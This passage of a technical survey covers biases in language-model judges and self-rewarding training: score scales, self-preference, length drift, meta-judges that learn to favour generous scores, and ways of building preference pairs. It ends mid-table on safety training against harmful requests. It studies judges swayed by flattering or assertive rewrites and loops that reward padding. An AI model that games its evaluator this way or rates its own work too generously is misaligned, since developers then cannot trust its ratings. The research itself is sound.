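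Many prompts describe what each score means, partly to stop judges from favouring certain numbers. Kim and colleagues tested a minimal version, which tells the judge to give the maximum score to a fully correct or excellent response. With the 6.2–7.2 scale, the share of ratings that moved by more than 10 points fell from 64.8 to 3.2 per cent on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, but only from 97.1 to 71.6 per cent on the open-ended prompts of Arena-Hard. Listing all the permitted scores helped less.

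This remedy aligns the scale but may add ties. With the instruction, GPT-5-mini gave 95.4 per cent of the MATH-500 answers the maximum score. That may be accurate if nearly all the answers were correct, but two correct answers that differ in clarity would then tie. A description of an excellent response helps to separate good responses only if some of them fall short of it. The judges in Rao and Callison-Burch's study had a description of every level and still placed the learners' essays too low.

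Replacing digits with other labels does not reliably avoid the problem of favoured numbers. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) tested letters and Roman numerals in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. On one benchmark, GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores was 0.569 with digits, 0.564 with letters and 0.575 with Roman numerals. Qwen3 8B's correlation fell from 0.509 with digits to 0.485 with letters and 0.480 with Roman numerals.

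#### Subtracting a smaller model's habits

Fujinuma's remedy, contrastive decoding, uses a second, weaker model from the same family. Both models read the same prompt, and the developer chooses the score with the highest value of

$$\log p_{\text{main}} - \lambda \log p_{\text{assistant}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the weaker model counts. Suppose the main judge gives a 4 a probability of 0.5 and a 5 a probability of 0.4, while the weaker one gives them 0.7 and 0.1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the values are about −0.51 for the 4 and 0.24 for the 5, so the judge's answer changes to 5. The idea is that the weaker model's strong preference for a 4 is mostly habit, and that the main judge shares it.

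For Qwen 2.5 14B, the method raised the average rank correlation with human ratings across the four scales from 0.392 to 0.438. Nearly all of the gain was on the unusual scales, 2–6 and 3–7. On the 1–5 scale, the correlation rose only from 0.468 to 0.470, so a developer could get the same benefit by using that scale. For Llama 3.1 8B, the method helped on two scales and slightly hurt on the other two. The assistant model also has to be weak enough. When Fujinuma used a 7-billion-parameter assistant with the 14-billion-parameter judge, the correlation on the 1–5 scale fell to 0.282, because the method also subtracted the assistant's correct judgments.

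*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) mentions a related approach by Asato and colleagues, who ask a model for random numbers to find out which it favours and then adjust its score probabilities. The paper instead reverses the scale, so that the lowest number means the best response, and checks whether the judge's verdicts change more than they do between ordinary repeated runs. A developer can run this check without access to probabilities.

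#### Rescaling, and asking for a comparison

Rescaling corrects inflated scores but does not break ties. If three answers all score 8, subtracting two points or stretching the scale leaves them equal. Rescaling is useful when the score itself matters, as with a pass mark. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, calibrating judges against anchor essays reduced the worst rate of wrongly failed essays from 56 to 10 per cent. It did not remove each judge's own disagreements about particular essays, which preference data depend on.

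The most obvious way to break a tie is to show the judge both responses. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 compared 7,000 pairs directly. It could declare a tie but almost always chose a winner, and its choices recovered much of the information that the 0 to 100 scores had lost. Much of the bunching in its scores therefore seems to have come from how it reported its judgement rather than from an inability to tell the responses apart.

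Weaker judges gain less from comparisons. The small models in Yu and colleagues' study gave contradictory answers on 24 to 45 per cent of pairs when the passages switched order, although the two passages in every pair had different human grades. Comparing only tied responses would at least limit the number of comparisons and confine position bias to those pairs.

### Do ties make the trained model worse?

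Gondara and colleagues tested whether the scoring format affects the trained models. For each format, they fine-tuned models on the highest-scoring responses and had four judges evaluate the results. They trained 66 models in all. Models trained on selected responses beat those trained on randomly chosen ones, but the researchers could not detect a difference between formats. Even the yes-or-no format, which produced ties on more than three-quarters of prompts, did about as well as the others.

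One likely reason is that responses tied for the top score are usually all good, so picking one at random does little harm when the model only has to imitate the winner. Ties do more harm when the developer is building training pairs, because each pair also needs a worse response. The self-rewarding experiment described earlier lost most of its possible pairs to ties because the judge gave nearly everything a 4.

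## A model's preference for its own responses, and repeated training on its own ratings

Self-preference is a model judge's tendency to favour its own responses more than their quality warrants. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes it among twelve biases of model judges, under the name self-enhancement. It is hard to measure because the judge's own responses may in fact be better. If a strong model compares its responses with a weak model's and chooses its own nine times out of ten, its responses may be better that often.

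### Recognition and familiarity

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) traces two explanations for models' preference for their own responses to studies from 2024. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had models judge summaries of news articles, and found that models that were better at recognising their own text favoured it more. This correlation doesn't show that recognition causes the preference, because a more capable model might be better at recognising its own summaries and also write better ones.

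Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri proposed that judges favour text that is familiar to them, whoever wrote it. The usual measure of familiarity is perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in response $y$, and $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to each token given the prompt and the earlier tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, and if every token has a probability of 0.1, it is 10. A model's own responses usually have low perplexity for that model, because it tends to generate tokens to which it assigns high probability. A judge that rates low-perplexity text higher would therefore appear to prefer its own responses, even if it could not identify which ones they were.

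*Beyond the Surface* (2025) offers some support for this, reporting that self-preference fell when responses from different models had a uniform style. But perplexity explains only part of judges' preferences. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, compared a judge's preferences between English and Chinese answers with its perplexity on each answer. The correlation was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9 to 16 per cent of the variation in preference. At the same perplexity gap, the judge favoured an English answer more strongly if the alternative was in Chinese. The study examined bias between languages, so the figures may differ for a judge's preference for its own responses.

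### Separating bias from quality

To separate bias from quality, researchers need an independent judgment of which response is better. For mathematics or code, a program can check the answers. For open-ended questions, researchers use human labels or, more often, ratings from other models.

Suppose a judge compares its own responses with those of another model, and its own are better on 70 per cent of prompts. It picks its own response 90 per cent of the time when that response is better and 40 per cent of the time when it is worse. It therefore picks its own in 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 75 per cent, of cases. This looks like a bias of 25 points when compared with an even split, but it is only 5 points above the 70 per cent of prompts on which the judge's responses are better.

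The 40 per cent of votes that went to a worse response may not reflect self-preference. A model that got a question wrong may also be poor at judging answers to it, and might vote for any wrong answer just as often. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) test for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. They take the prompts on which the judge's own response lost to a reference response, replace the judge's response with a losing response from another model, and ask the judge to vote again. Only the difference between the two rates counts as self-preference. If the judge in the example votes for other models' losing responses 36 per cent of the time, its self-preference on those prompts is 4 percentage points.

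Roytburg and colleagues reran the experiments of four earlier studies with this control, using 16 models and 9 datasets. On average, they attribute 89.6 per cent of the measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty. In 44 per cent of experiments, the judge showed no self-preference or favoured other models' losing responses. The abstract gives 89.6 per cent as the value of a different quantity, so the individual results are safer to rely on.

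| Judge | Material | Votes for its own losing response | Excess over other models' losing responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reading questions | 33.5% | −7.6 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Reading questions | 35.3% | 6.5 points |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | AlpacaEval | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | AlpacaEval | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | AlpacaEval | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | AlpacaEval | 22.3% | 11.9 points |
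| Gemma 2 9B | AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 22.9 points |

The smallest Qwen model chose almost at random, whether or not the losing response was its own. The larger Qwen models chose their own losing responses less often, but the excess over their rate for other losing responses grew with model size, and made up more than half of the raw rate for the 32-billion-parameter model. Uncertainty therefore explains the apparent self-preference of weak judges much better than that of stronger ones, which developers would normally choose.

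The control matches responses only on whether they lost to the reference, not on how badly, and this weakness could produce the same pattern. A 32-billion-parameter model may lose narrowly where a weaker model loses by a wide margin, so a judge could reasonably vote for the larger model's response more often. This matters less for the reading questions, which have official answers, than for AlpacaEval, where a panel of three other models decided which response was better. The researchers also let judges reason before voting, and found only limited evidence that this reduces the bias.

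#### A test without any writing

Chae and colleagues avoided the problem of style by giving the judges no model-written text. Ten recent models each chose 20 items from a list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients, such as events and characters, and repeated the task 30 times. The same ten models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four criteria, without being told which model had made each one. The models' choices were distinctive enough that a simple classifier identified which model had made a selection 50.7 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

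Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average rating than those of other models. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also ranked its selections among the best. Grok 4.3 and a small Qwen model rated their own selections significantly lower than those of other models.

The researchers then estimated self-preference, adjusting for each judge's severity and the quality of each model's selections. The estimate was 0.18 points with all ten judges and 0.003 without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which had put at least 81 per cent of their ratings on two adjacent scores. Because removing judges can make an effect disappear, a second analysis kept all ten and let the effect vary between them. It also found no significant self-preference on average, but the effect differed greatly between judges. Some judges could therefore favour themselves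 while others do the opposite, leaving an average near zero.

Every selection used the same prewritten sentences, so the experiment couldn't detect a preference for familiar wording. It is evidence only against a model having a general preference for its own choices.

In a second experiment, the judges rated selections labelled either "your own selection" or "another language model", and half of the labels were false. All ten judges gave higher scores under the first label. For selections the judge had made, the average was 4.92 under the first label and 4.50 under the second. For selections it hadn't made, the averages were 4.91 and 4.48. The label therefore changed scores by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, while whether the judge had actually made the selection made almost no difference. Chae and colleagues cite a study in which model names had a similar effect, with the label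 "Claude" raising scores from several judges and "Gemini" lowering them. A rating prompt should therefore leave out who wrote the response, as the self-rating prompts described earlier do.

### Where self-preference distorts preference data

In a response pool, self-preference helps one model at the expense of the others. Suppose four models wrote carpet answers A, B, C and D, which deserve 8, 8, 7 and 9, and the judge wrote A. If the judge adds a point to its own answer, A ties with D at 9, which removes the training pair that would have taught the model being trained to include D's warning. A also beats B, which creates a pair that rewards A's style over an equally good answer. GPT-4 judged pools containing its own answers for about a quarter of the UltraFeedback prompts, and GPT-4o was both the judge and a member of the pool for the Tülu 3 data.

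Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, compared how ten models judged their own answers with how the other models judged them. The models answered 500 Arena-Hard prompts, then compared the answers in pairs. GLM-4-Flash gave its own answers a win rate of 34 per cent, while the other judges gave them 18 per cent on average. GPT-4o gave its own answers 26 per cent, and the others gave them 42 per cent. The baseline is other models' ratings rather than human ones, so some of the differences may reflect a judge's unusual standards.

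As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues train a small network to move each judge towards the consensus. One of the network's inputs is how closely each answer resembles the judge's own. On 100 other prompts with human labels, the average correlation between the judges' rankings and the human ranking rose from 0.65 to 0.81. Zhang and colleagues warn that a bias shared by most judges would remain, because it would be part of the consensus. A developer can avoid the most direct form of self-preference by leaving the judge's own model out of the pool of models that write the responses.

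Excluding the judge's own responses may not be enough to avoid this bias if the judge favors familiar wording, because related models probably write similarly. Related models include other sizes of the same model and models trained on its responses. This is an inference from the familiarity explanation, and none of the experiments above tested it directly.

#### When the judge wrote every response

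In self-rating, all the candidates come from the judge, so a bonus for its own work cancels, like the fixed offset in the earlier model of inflated scores. A taste for familiar wording doesn't cancel. The gap between the judge's scores for two of its own responses is

$$s(y_1) - s(y_2) = q(y_1) - q(y_2) + \lambda\,[f(y_1) - f(y_2)],$$

where $q$ is the quality of a response, $f$ is the average log-probability of its tokens, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the judge's taste for familiar text.

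Suppose D is one point better than A, but its warning about a hidden corner is less predictable, so $f$ is 0.5 lower for D. With $\lambda = 2$, D's lead disappears. With a larger $\lambda$, A becomes the chosen response. Training then makes A's wording more probable, and that wording is even more familiar to the judge in the next round. A bias toward long responses works the same way, because samples from one model differ in length.

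### Training on self-ratings, round after round

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 doubled over two rounds of training on its own ratings, and its responses more than doubled in length. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) repeated the procedure with Mistral-7B-Instruct in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*. Nearly all of the apparent progress after three rounds was due to length. The ordinary win rate rose from 16.1 to 28.4 per cent, while the average response became 85 per cent longer. The length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the evaluator's bias toward long responses, rose from 23.5 to 26.7 per cent in the first round and then fell back to 24.0.

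Other models have done better with the same loop, though their gains have also tended to slow or stop after a few rounds. Three papers attribute this to different faults and change the loop to address them. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Change to the loop | Model | At the start | Ordinary self-rewarding | Changed loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 22.9% | 35.5% | 39.4% |
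| Zhou and colleagues | Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 10.7–10.8% | 10.7% | 24.9% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Mistral 7B Instruct | 22.1–23.5% | 24.0% | 35.0% |
| *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* | Llama 3.1 8B | 8.7% | 19.9% | 27.9% |
| *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* | Qwen 2.5 7B | 11.5% | 21.5% | 34.0% |
| *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* | Llama 3.1 70B | 20.0% | 35.6% | 38.7% |

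In the first row, the ordinary loop also includes the paper's length control. Starting models and training details differ, so the figures are comparable within a row but not between papers. A GPT-4 model judged the responses throughout, so none of these win rates comes from human ratings.

#### Meta-Rewarding: judging the judgements

The ordinary loop trains a model to write better responses but does not directly train it to judge them. Meta-Rewarding adds a third role, the meta-judge. The model writes seven responses to each prompt, rates each one eleven times with the five-point prompt, and then acts as meta-judge by comparing its own written judgements.

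For each prompt, the team picked the response whose ratings varied most, since the judge was least certain about it. The meta-judge compared judgements of that response two at a time, in both orders, and picked the one that had applied the criteria better. To offset position bias, a win in the favoured position counted for less. If 60 per cent of all wins went to the first position, a win there counted 0.4 and a win in the second position 0.6. The team used the results to score each judgement and paired the highest-scoring judgement with the lowest. It then used DPO to train the model on these pairs and on ordinary pairs of responses.

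The team also changed how ratings become pairs of responses, to stop the growth in length. Let $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ be the highest and lowest average ratings for a prompt. Any response rated at least

$$(1-\rho)\,S_{\max} + \rho\,S_{\min}$$

counts as equally good, and the shortest of these becomes the chosen response. A matching band at the bottom supplies the longest response as the rejected one. Suppose D, A, B and C have average ratings of 4.8, 4.6, 4.5 and 3.0, and $\rho$ is 0.2. The threshold is 4.44, so D, A and B all qualify, and A wins because it is the shortest. This removes the reward for padding, but here it also removes the reward for D's useful warning.

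Setting $\rho = 0$ switches the rule off. Doing this in the last round of the ordinary loop lowered the length-controlled win rate from 35.5 to 34.7 per cent and made responses slightly longer. Leaving the rule out of all four rounds could have a much larger effect.

Most of the improvement on AlpacaEval 2 came without meta-judging. The model scored 25.5 per cent after initial training on rating examples and 35.5 per cent after the ordinary loop with length control. Meta-judging added about four points. On Arena-Hard, the best score was 29.1 per cent with the meta-judge and 28.2 per cent without it, a difference well within the margin of error of about two points.

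The effect of meta-judging on the models' judging also faded. The team had each model pick its highest- and lowest-rated responses, then checked whether GPT-4 ranked them in the same order. After two rounds, agreement was 61.6 per cent with meta-judging and 54.9 per cent without. After four rounds, the figures were 64.5 and 64.4 per cent.

One reason is that the meta-judge, which was the same model as the judge, developed strong biases of its own. Before this training, it preferred the judgement that gave the higher score 63 per cent of the time. After one round, it did so 98 per cent of the time. When two judgements gave the same score, it chose the one in the first position 48 per cent of the time before training and 88 per cent after. The judge learned from these choices to score generously, and its average rating rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to distinguish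 good responses. The team trained the judge in only the first two of the four rounds.

#### Making two internal rewards agree

Zhou and colleagues looked for errors by comparing two rewards from the same model. The first comes from asking the model to judge responses. The second is the reward in the DPO equation, which rises as training makes a response more probable than it was under the reference model. If the model has learned consistent preferences, both rewards should rank two responses the same way.

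In an ordinary self-rewarding loop with Mistral 7B, the DPO reward and the model's own judgements disagreed on 48 to 52 per cent of pairs, about the rate expected by chance. They also disagreed on about half of the pairs from the previous round, which the model had just trained on. The DPO reward usually reproduces its training labels, so Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model's new judgements often contradicted those it had made one round earlier.

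The judge was also weak. The fine-tuned Mistral 7B was right on only about half of the RewardBench pairs that it didn't score as ties, and the Instruct version on about 60 per cent. The first model's training pairs were therefore close to random, which probably explains why the ordinary loop didn't improve it.

The method computes both rewards during training and uses a pair for DPO only when the two rewards agree. A second loss pulls the two probabilities together whenever either one meets a confidence threshold of 0.7. The method averages four verdicts, which come from running two judge prompts with the responses in both orders. The later rounds also penalize length.

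The method also beat training on labels from Skywork-Reward, a separate reward model. That training raised the fine-tuned Mistral 7B's score from 10.2 to 15.9 per cent. When the researchers repeated the final round without the consistency loss, the result fell from 24.9 to 22.7 per cent, and without the selection of pairs it fell to 22.4. Scores on general knowledge and school mathematics barely changed, so the method seems to have improved how the model answers rather than its knowledge.

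In these tests, pairs on which the two rewards agreed had more accurate labels than either reward gave alone. But both rewards come from the same model and can share a bias. If both give higher scores to long responses, they will agree on the longer one, so the method still needs a length penalty.

#### Temporal Self-Rewarding: older and newer responses

As a model improves, its worst response to a prompt improves too. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* used GPT-4o-mini to score the chosen and rejected responses from each round of an ordinary self-rewarding loop with Llama 3.1 8B. The gap between their scores shrank to about a ninth of its original size, and the model's internal representations of the two kinds of response became more alike.

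This weakens training, as the gradient of the DPO loss shows:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\hat r)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\hat r$ is the difference between the DPO rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. The term in square brackets is the change that would make the chosen response more likely, minus the change that would do the same for the rejected one. When the two responses are nearly the same, these changes nearly cancel and the model learns almost nothing. The team proves that, under a smoothness assumption, the bracketed term shrinks proportionally as the two responses' representations get closer.

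Their solution takes the two sides of each pair from different stages of training:

1. The current model and the original fine-tuned model each write seven responses, and the current model rates all fourteen.
2. The current model's best response is the chosen one. The lowest-rated of the fourteen is the rejected one, and it often comes from the original model.
3. The team trains a temporary "future" model on these pairs.
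4. The future model writes seven more responses. If the current model rates one of them above the chosen response, it takes that response's place.
5. The current model trains on the updated pairs and becomes the model for the next round.

Each round takes about twice the work, so the team compared two rounds of this method with four of the ordinary loop. Most of the benefit came from the old rejected responses. Llama 3.1 8B reached 25.7 per cent after four rounds with those alone, compared with 27.9 for the full method and 19.9 for the ordinary loop. The advantage was much smaller for the 70-billion-parameter model, at 3.1 points with length control and less than one point without it.

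Using old responses as the rejected side of the pairs may teach the model to avoid any habits that distinguish its earlier writing, including harmless ones such as brevity. Average response length on AlpacaEval rose from 1,324 to 2,063, although the ordinary loop also produced longer responses.

The team also replaced self-rating with Auto-J, a separate judge. The 6-billion-parameter version gave results similar to self-rating, and the 13-billion-parameter version gave clearly better ones in both loops. But an outside judge did worse than self-rating in the first round of the Meta-Rewarding experiment, where pairs selected by a 34-billion-parameter reward model produced a win rate of 24.6 per cent, against 27.9 per cent for self-rating. The Meta-Rewarding team suspected that the reward model favoured long responses.

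### A guarantee about confidence

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, give a mathematical guarantee for repeated self-rewarding, but for a different reward from the one in these experiments. Their model never reads a rating prompt. The reward for a response is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it:

$$r_t(y \mid x) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x).$$

This is the familiarity term from the earlier formula, without quality. By the result behind DPO, the ideal update multiplies each response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales. With $\beta = 1$, each round therefore squares the probabilities before rescaling them. Suppose a model gives the bleach answer E a probability of 0.5, A 0.3 and D 0.2.

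| Answer | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| A | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The model becomes surer of the response that it already thought most likely, whether or not that response is any good.

The theorem bounds the failure rate $F$, the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own most likely response a probability of $1-\delta$ or less:

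$$F \lesssim \frac{u+v}{\gamma\,\delta\,\sqrt{n}}, \qquad u = c^{-1/2}, \qquad v = \kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

- $n$ is the number of pairs in each round, and $T$ is the number of rounds.
- $\kappa_0$ measures how unsure the starting model is. It is the average, over prompts, of 1 divided by the probability of the model's most likely response.
- $c$ is the lowest probability that the model gives to its most likely response, on any prompt in any round.
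- $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely response and the next.

The bound holds with high probability, omits logarithmic factors, and assumes that the model class contains the ideal solution. The term $v$, which represents the effect of a poor starting model, shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues also prove that a single round can't avoid that effect in the worst case, which is their argument for repeating the process.

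The bound may be of little use for long responses. If a model gives each token of its most likely 100-token response a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about 0.00003. If $c$ has that value, and there are 5,000 pairs with $\gamma = 1$ and $\delta = 0.5$, the part of the bound that comes from $u$ is already about 5.5. The bound is an upper limit on a probability, so it gives no information when it is above 1.

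Fu and colleagues say that the early rounds are not meant to fit an outside preference, and they present the theory as an explanation of the earlier experimental results. The link between the theory and those results is loose, because the experiments mostly used prompted ratings, and the correlations that Zhou, Luo and colleagues found suggest that a judge's verdict can differ considerably from its log-probabilities. The theory fits best where a model's most likely answer is usually correct. Fu and colleagues cite work in which raw log-probability was a better reward than trained reward models on reasoning problems.

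## Turning ratings and comparisons into training pairs

Before training starts, a developer must decide whether the judge will rate or compare responses, which pairs to keep, and which models will write the responses. These decisions determine which of the judge's errors reach the trained model.

### Ratings or comparisons

Comparing every pair of $n$ responses in both orders takes $n(n-1)$ calls to the judge model, while rating them takes only $n$. In 2023, Bansal and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to do both for five responses to each of about 5,000 instructions. The ratings cost 150 dollars, and the comparisons in both orders cost 600. The comparisons produced fewer ties, so more of them could become training pairs, but each usable pair still cost over three times as much as one from the ratings.

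GPT-3.5's ratings and comparisons disagreed with each other at nearly the same rate as the human ones described earlier, on just under 60 per cent of pairs. In most of these cases, one format gave a tie and the other a winner. The two formats named opposite winners in 9 per cent of all pairs for GPT-3.5 and 14 per cent for people, but many pairs could not be reversed because at least one format gave a tie. When both formats named a winner, they named different ones 38 per cent of the time for GPT-3.5 and 34 per cent for people, compared with the 50 per cent expected from coin flips. All the responses came from one small model, Alpaca-7B, so many were probably close in quality.

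The feedback format also affected the reward models trained on it. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses from Alpaca-7B. When people compared the chosen responses with those of an older OpenAI model, Alpaca's win rate rose from 33.9 per cent to 39.2 with the ratings-based reward model and 45.1 with the comparison-based one. When people rated the responses instead, the gains were 5.0 points with the ratings-based model and 4.3 with the comparison-based one, so the comparison-based model no longer had an advantage. AlpacaEval and similar benchmarks rely on comparisons, and may therefore favour models trained on comparisons.

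Comparisons are also easier to sway than ratings with features unrelated to quality. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took pairs of MT-Bench answers and had another model rewrite the judge's less preferred answer. The rewrite was meant to make the answer more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing its content. The judge switched to the rewritten answer about 35 per cent of the time in comparisons and about 9 per cent of the time with ratings from 1 to 7. The judges were Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and the large ones were about as easy to sway as the small ones.

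Ratings are this stable partly because they are coarse. When two answers followed every formatting instruction equally well, the judges gave them the same rating 85 to 93 per cent of the time, but declared a tie in only 2 to 7 per cent of comparisons. A judge that gives nearly every answer the same rating is hard to sway, but its ratings are not very informative. But Tripathi and colleagues also tested pairs in which one answer broke some of the instructions. The judges generally identified the better answer in both formats until the worse one was rewritten to sound assertive. Comparisons then became much less accurate, especially if the worse answer broke only one or two instructions, while ratings hardly changed.

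This seems to conflict with the earlier result that GPT-5's comparisons recovered differences hidden by its tied ratings. Comparisons probably magnify any small difference, whether or not it matters. D's warning is a small difference from A that a developer would want the judge to notice. B differs from A only in layout, but a judge comparing them would probably still pick a winner. Comparing only the responses with tied ratings saves money, but those are also the pairs where the judge is most likely to choose based on tone.

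### Circular preferences

Comparisons can form a cycle, with the judge preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, whereas ratings always put responses in a consistent order, with ties. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for such cycles in comparisons of three models' answers to the AlpacaEval prompts, showing the judges every pair in both orders.

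With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, about 4 per cent of prompts produced a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A) when the three models clearly differed in ability, and 8 per cent when they were closely matched. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figure was 21 to 23 per cent whichever models it compared. A judge that chose at random between each pair would produce a circle 25 per cent of the time, so by this measure GPT-3.5 Turbo was barely better than chance. Position bias explained only some of the circles. Tripathi and colleagues found circular preferences in 10.8 per cent of their UltraFeedback samples with Llama 3 8B as the judge and 7.6 per cent with the 70B version.

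A judge's probabilities can be inconsistent even when its preferences don't form a circle. Suppose it gives D a 0.7 probability of beating A, and A a 0.7 probability of beating C. Under the Bradley-Terry model, D should then beat C with a probability of about 0.84. If the judge gives 0.55 instead, it still ranks D above A and A above C, but no set of rewards fits all three probabilities.

A circular preference among three responses does limited harm if the developer keeps all three pairs. Each response wins once and loses once, so a Bradley-Terry reward model fits the pairs best by giving all three responses the same reward, and the labels largely cancel out. The danger is greater if the developer makes only some of the comparisons to save money, because the circle then goes unnoticed and the remaining pairs look like clear preferences. *ELSPR* (2025) describes a method for removing circular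 preferences from the data used to train judges. It reports that an earlier attempt to reduce them with six prompt templates achieved little.

Having the judge rank several responses at once rules out circular preferences, but how it ranks two responses can then depend on which others are in the list. Tripathi and colleagues had Llama 3 models rank three responses, then replaced one of them. The replacement reversed the ranking of the other two in 7 to 17 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the order of the responses.

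### Which pairs to keep

In the carpet example, the judge rated A and B at 8, C at 7 and D at 9. The table shows the training pairs that four rules produce from these ratings, and how a one-point error changes the pairs. Each pair lists the chosen response first. If responses tie for the highest rating, the developer picks one at random.

| Rule | Original ratings | D rated 8 by mistake | A rated 9 by mistake |
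|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair except ties | D over A, B and C; A over C; B over C | A, B and D each over C | D over B and C; A over B and C; B over C |
| Best against worst | D over C | A, B or D over C | A or D over C |
| Best against a random lower one | D over A, B or C | A, B or D over C | A or D over B or C |
| Gap of at least two points | D over C | None | A and D each over C |

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* pairs the best response with the worst. This is fairly safe here, since C stays on the rejected side in every column. But D and C differ in several ways, and the pair mostly teaches the model to give instructions instead of recommending a professional. Only the pairs of D with A and B isolate the warning about testing the detergent. Tülu 3 pairs the best response with a random lower-rated one, which produces one of those two pairs two-thirds of the time. If the judge overrates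 A, keeping every pair except ties loses the pair with D chosen over A and adds one with A chosen over B. The added pair teaches the model only to prefer plain paragraphs.

The most common mistakes involve responses that deserve the same score. Suppose the judge independently rates each response one point too high 10 per cent of the time and one point too low 10 per cent of the time. It then puts D and A, which deserve scores one point apart, in the wrong order only 1 per cent of the time and ties them 16 per cent of the time. But it gives different ratings to A and B, which deserve the same score, 34 per cent of the time, and each time this creates a meaningless training pair. Requiring a gap of two points cuts that figure to 2 per cent, but it also discards the pair of D and A 83 per cent of the time.

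Soft labels avoid the choice between keeping a pair and dropping it. Let $p$ be the judge's probability that the first response is better, and $h$ the lead in reward that the model in training currently gives it. The slope of the loss is

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dh} = \sigma(h) - p.$$

In a version of DPO adapted to soft labels, $h$ starts at zero, so a hard label ($p = 1$) pushes the rewards of the two responses apart with a strength of 0.5, and a label of 0.7 does so with a strength of 0.2. A label of 0.5 has no effect at first. If training on other pairs later gives B a higher reward than A, the 0.5 label pulls the two rewards back together, an effect that is lost if ties are discarded. An error in the judge's probability makes the push stronger or weaker, and only a large error reverses its direction.

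*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence on how large a gap training needs. The study built 21 datasets from the Tülu 3 prompts, each pairing responses from two sizes of Qwen 2.5, with the larger model's response always chosen. GPT-4o rated 10,000 responses from each model on a scale from 1 to 5. The trained models improved as the average rating gap between the two response models grew to about 0.55 points, and then levelled off. This doesn't show that every pair needs a gap of that size, because many pairs in a dataset with that average must have had no gap or one in the wrong direction.

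### When one model writes most of the chosen responses

When the models in a pool differ in strength, the strongest one supplies many of the chosen responses, even if the judge is fair. Its style then becomes a clue to which response was chosen. UltraFeedback mixed models of different sizes to reduce this risk.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how strong this clue is when one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one. Take any superficial feature, such as a numbered list, and let $p_c$ and $p_r$ be the shares of the two models' responses that have it. Someone who could see only that feature would identify the chosen response with an accuracy of

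$$\mathrm{Acc} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

If the first model uses numbered lists in 70 per cent of its responses and the second in 20 per cent, the accuracy is 75 per cent. Collecting more pairs from the same two models does not change this. An overall average can also hide the problem. Suppose one model uses lists in 90 per cent of its cooking answers and 10 per cent of its coding answers, and the other does the opposite. Over the whole dataset, list use does not seem to predict which response was chosen, but within each topic it identifies the chosen response 90 per cent of the time.

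Letting a judge pick the winner weakens the clue. If the list-loving model wins 80 per cent of the time instead of always, the accuracy in the first example falls from 75 to 65 per cent. It falls to 50 per cent only if lists are equally common among winners and losers, which is more likely in a large pool of models. But Curci and colleagues acknowledge that a feature common to all strong models, such as longer answers, would remain a clue however many models took part.

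#### Safety training

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, tested how the source of responses affects safety training. They trained six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with DPO on the same 10,000 prompts, and varied only the source of the responses and how they were paired. They gave each model 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. GPT-4o rated the replies from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and a 5 counted as a successful attack. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded after three kinds of training. In the last two columns, a reward model picked the best and worst responses.

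| Model in training | GPT-4o's response over the model's own | Best over worst from 11 models | Best over worst of the model's own |
|---|---|---|---|
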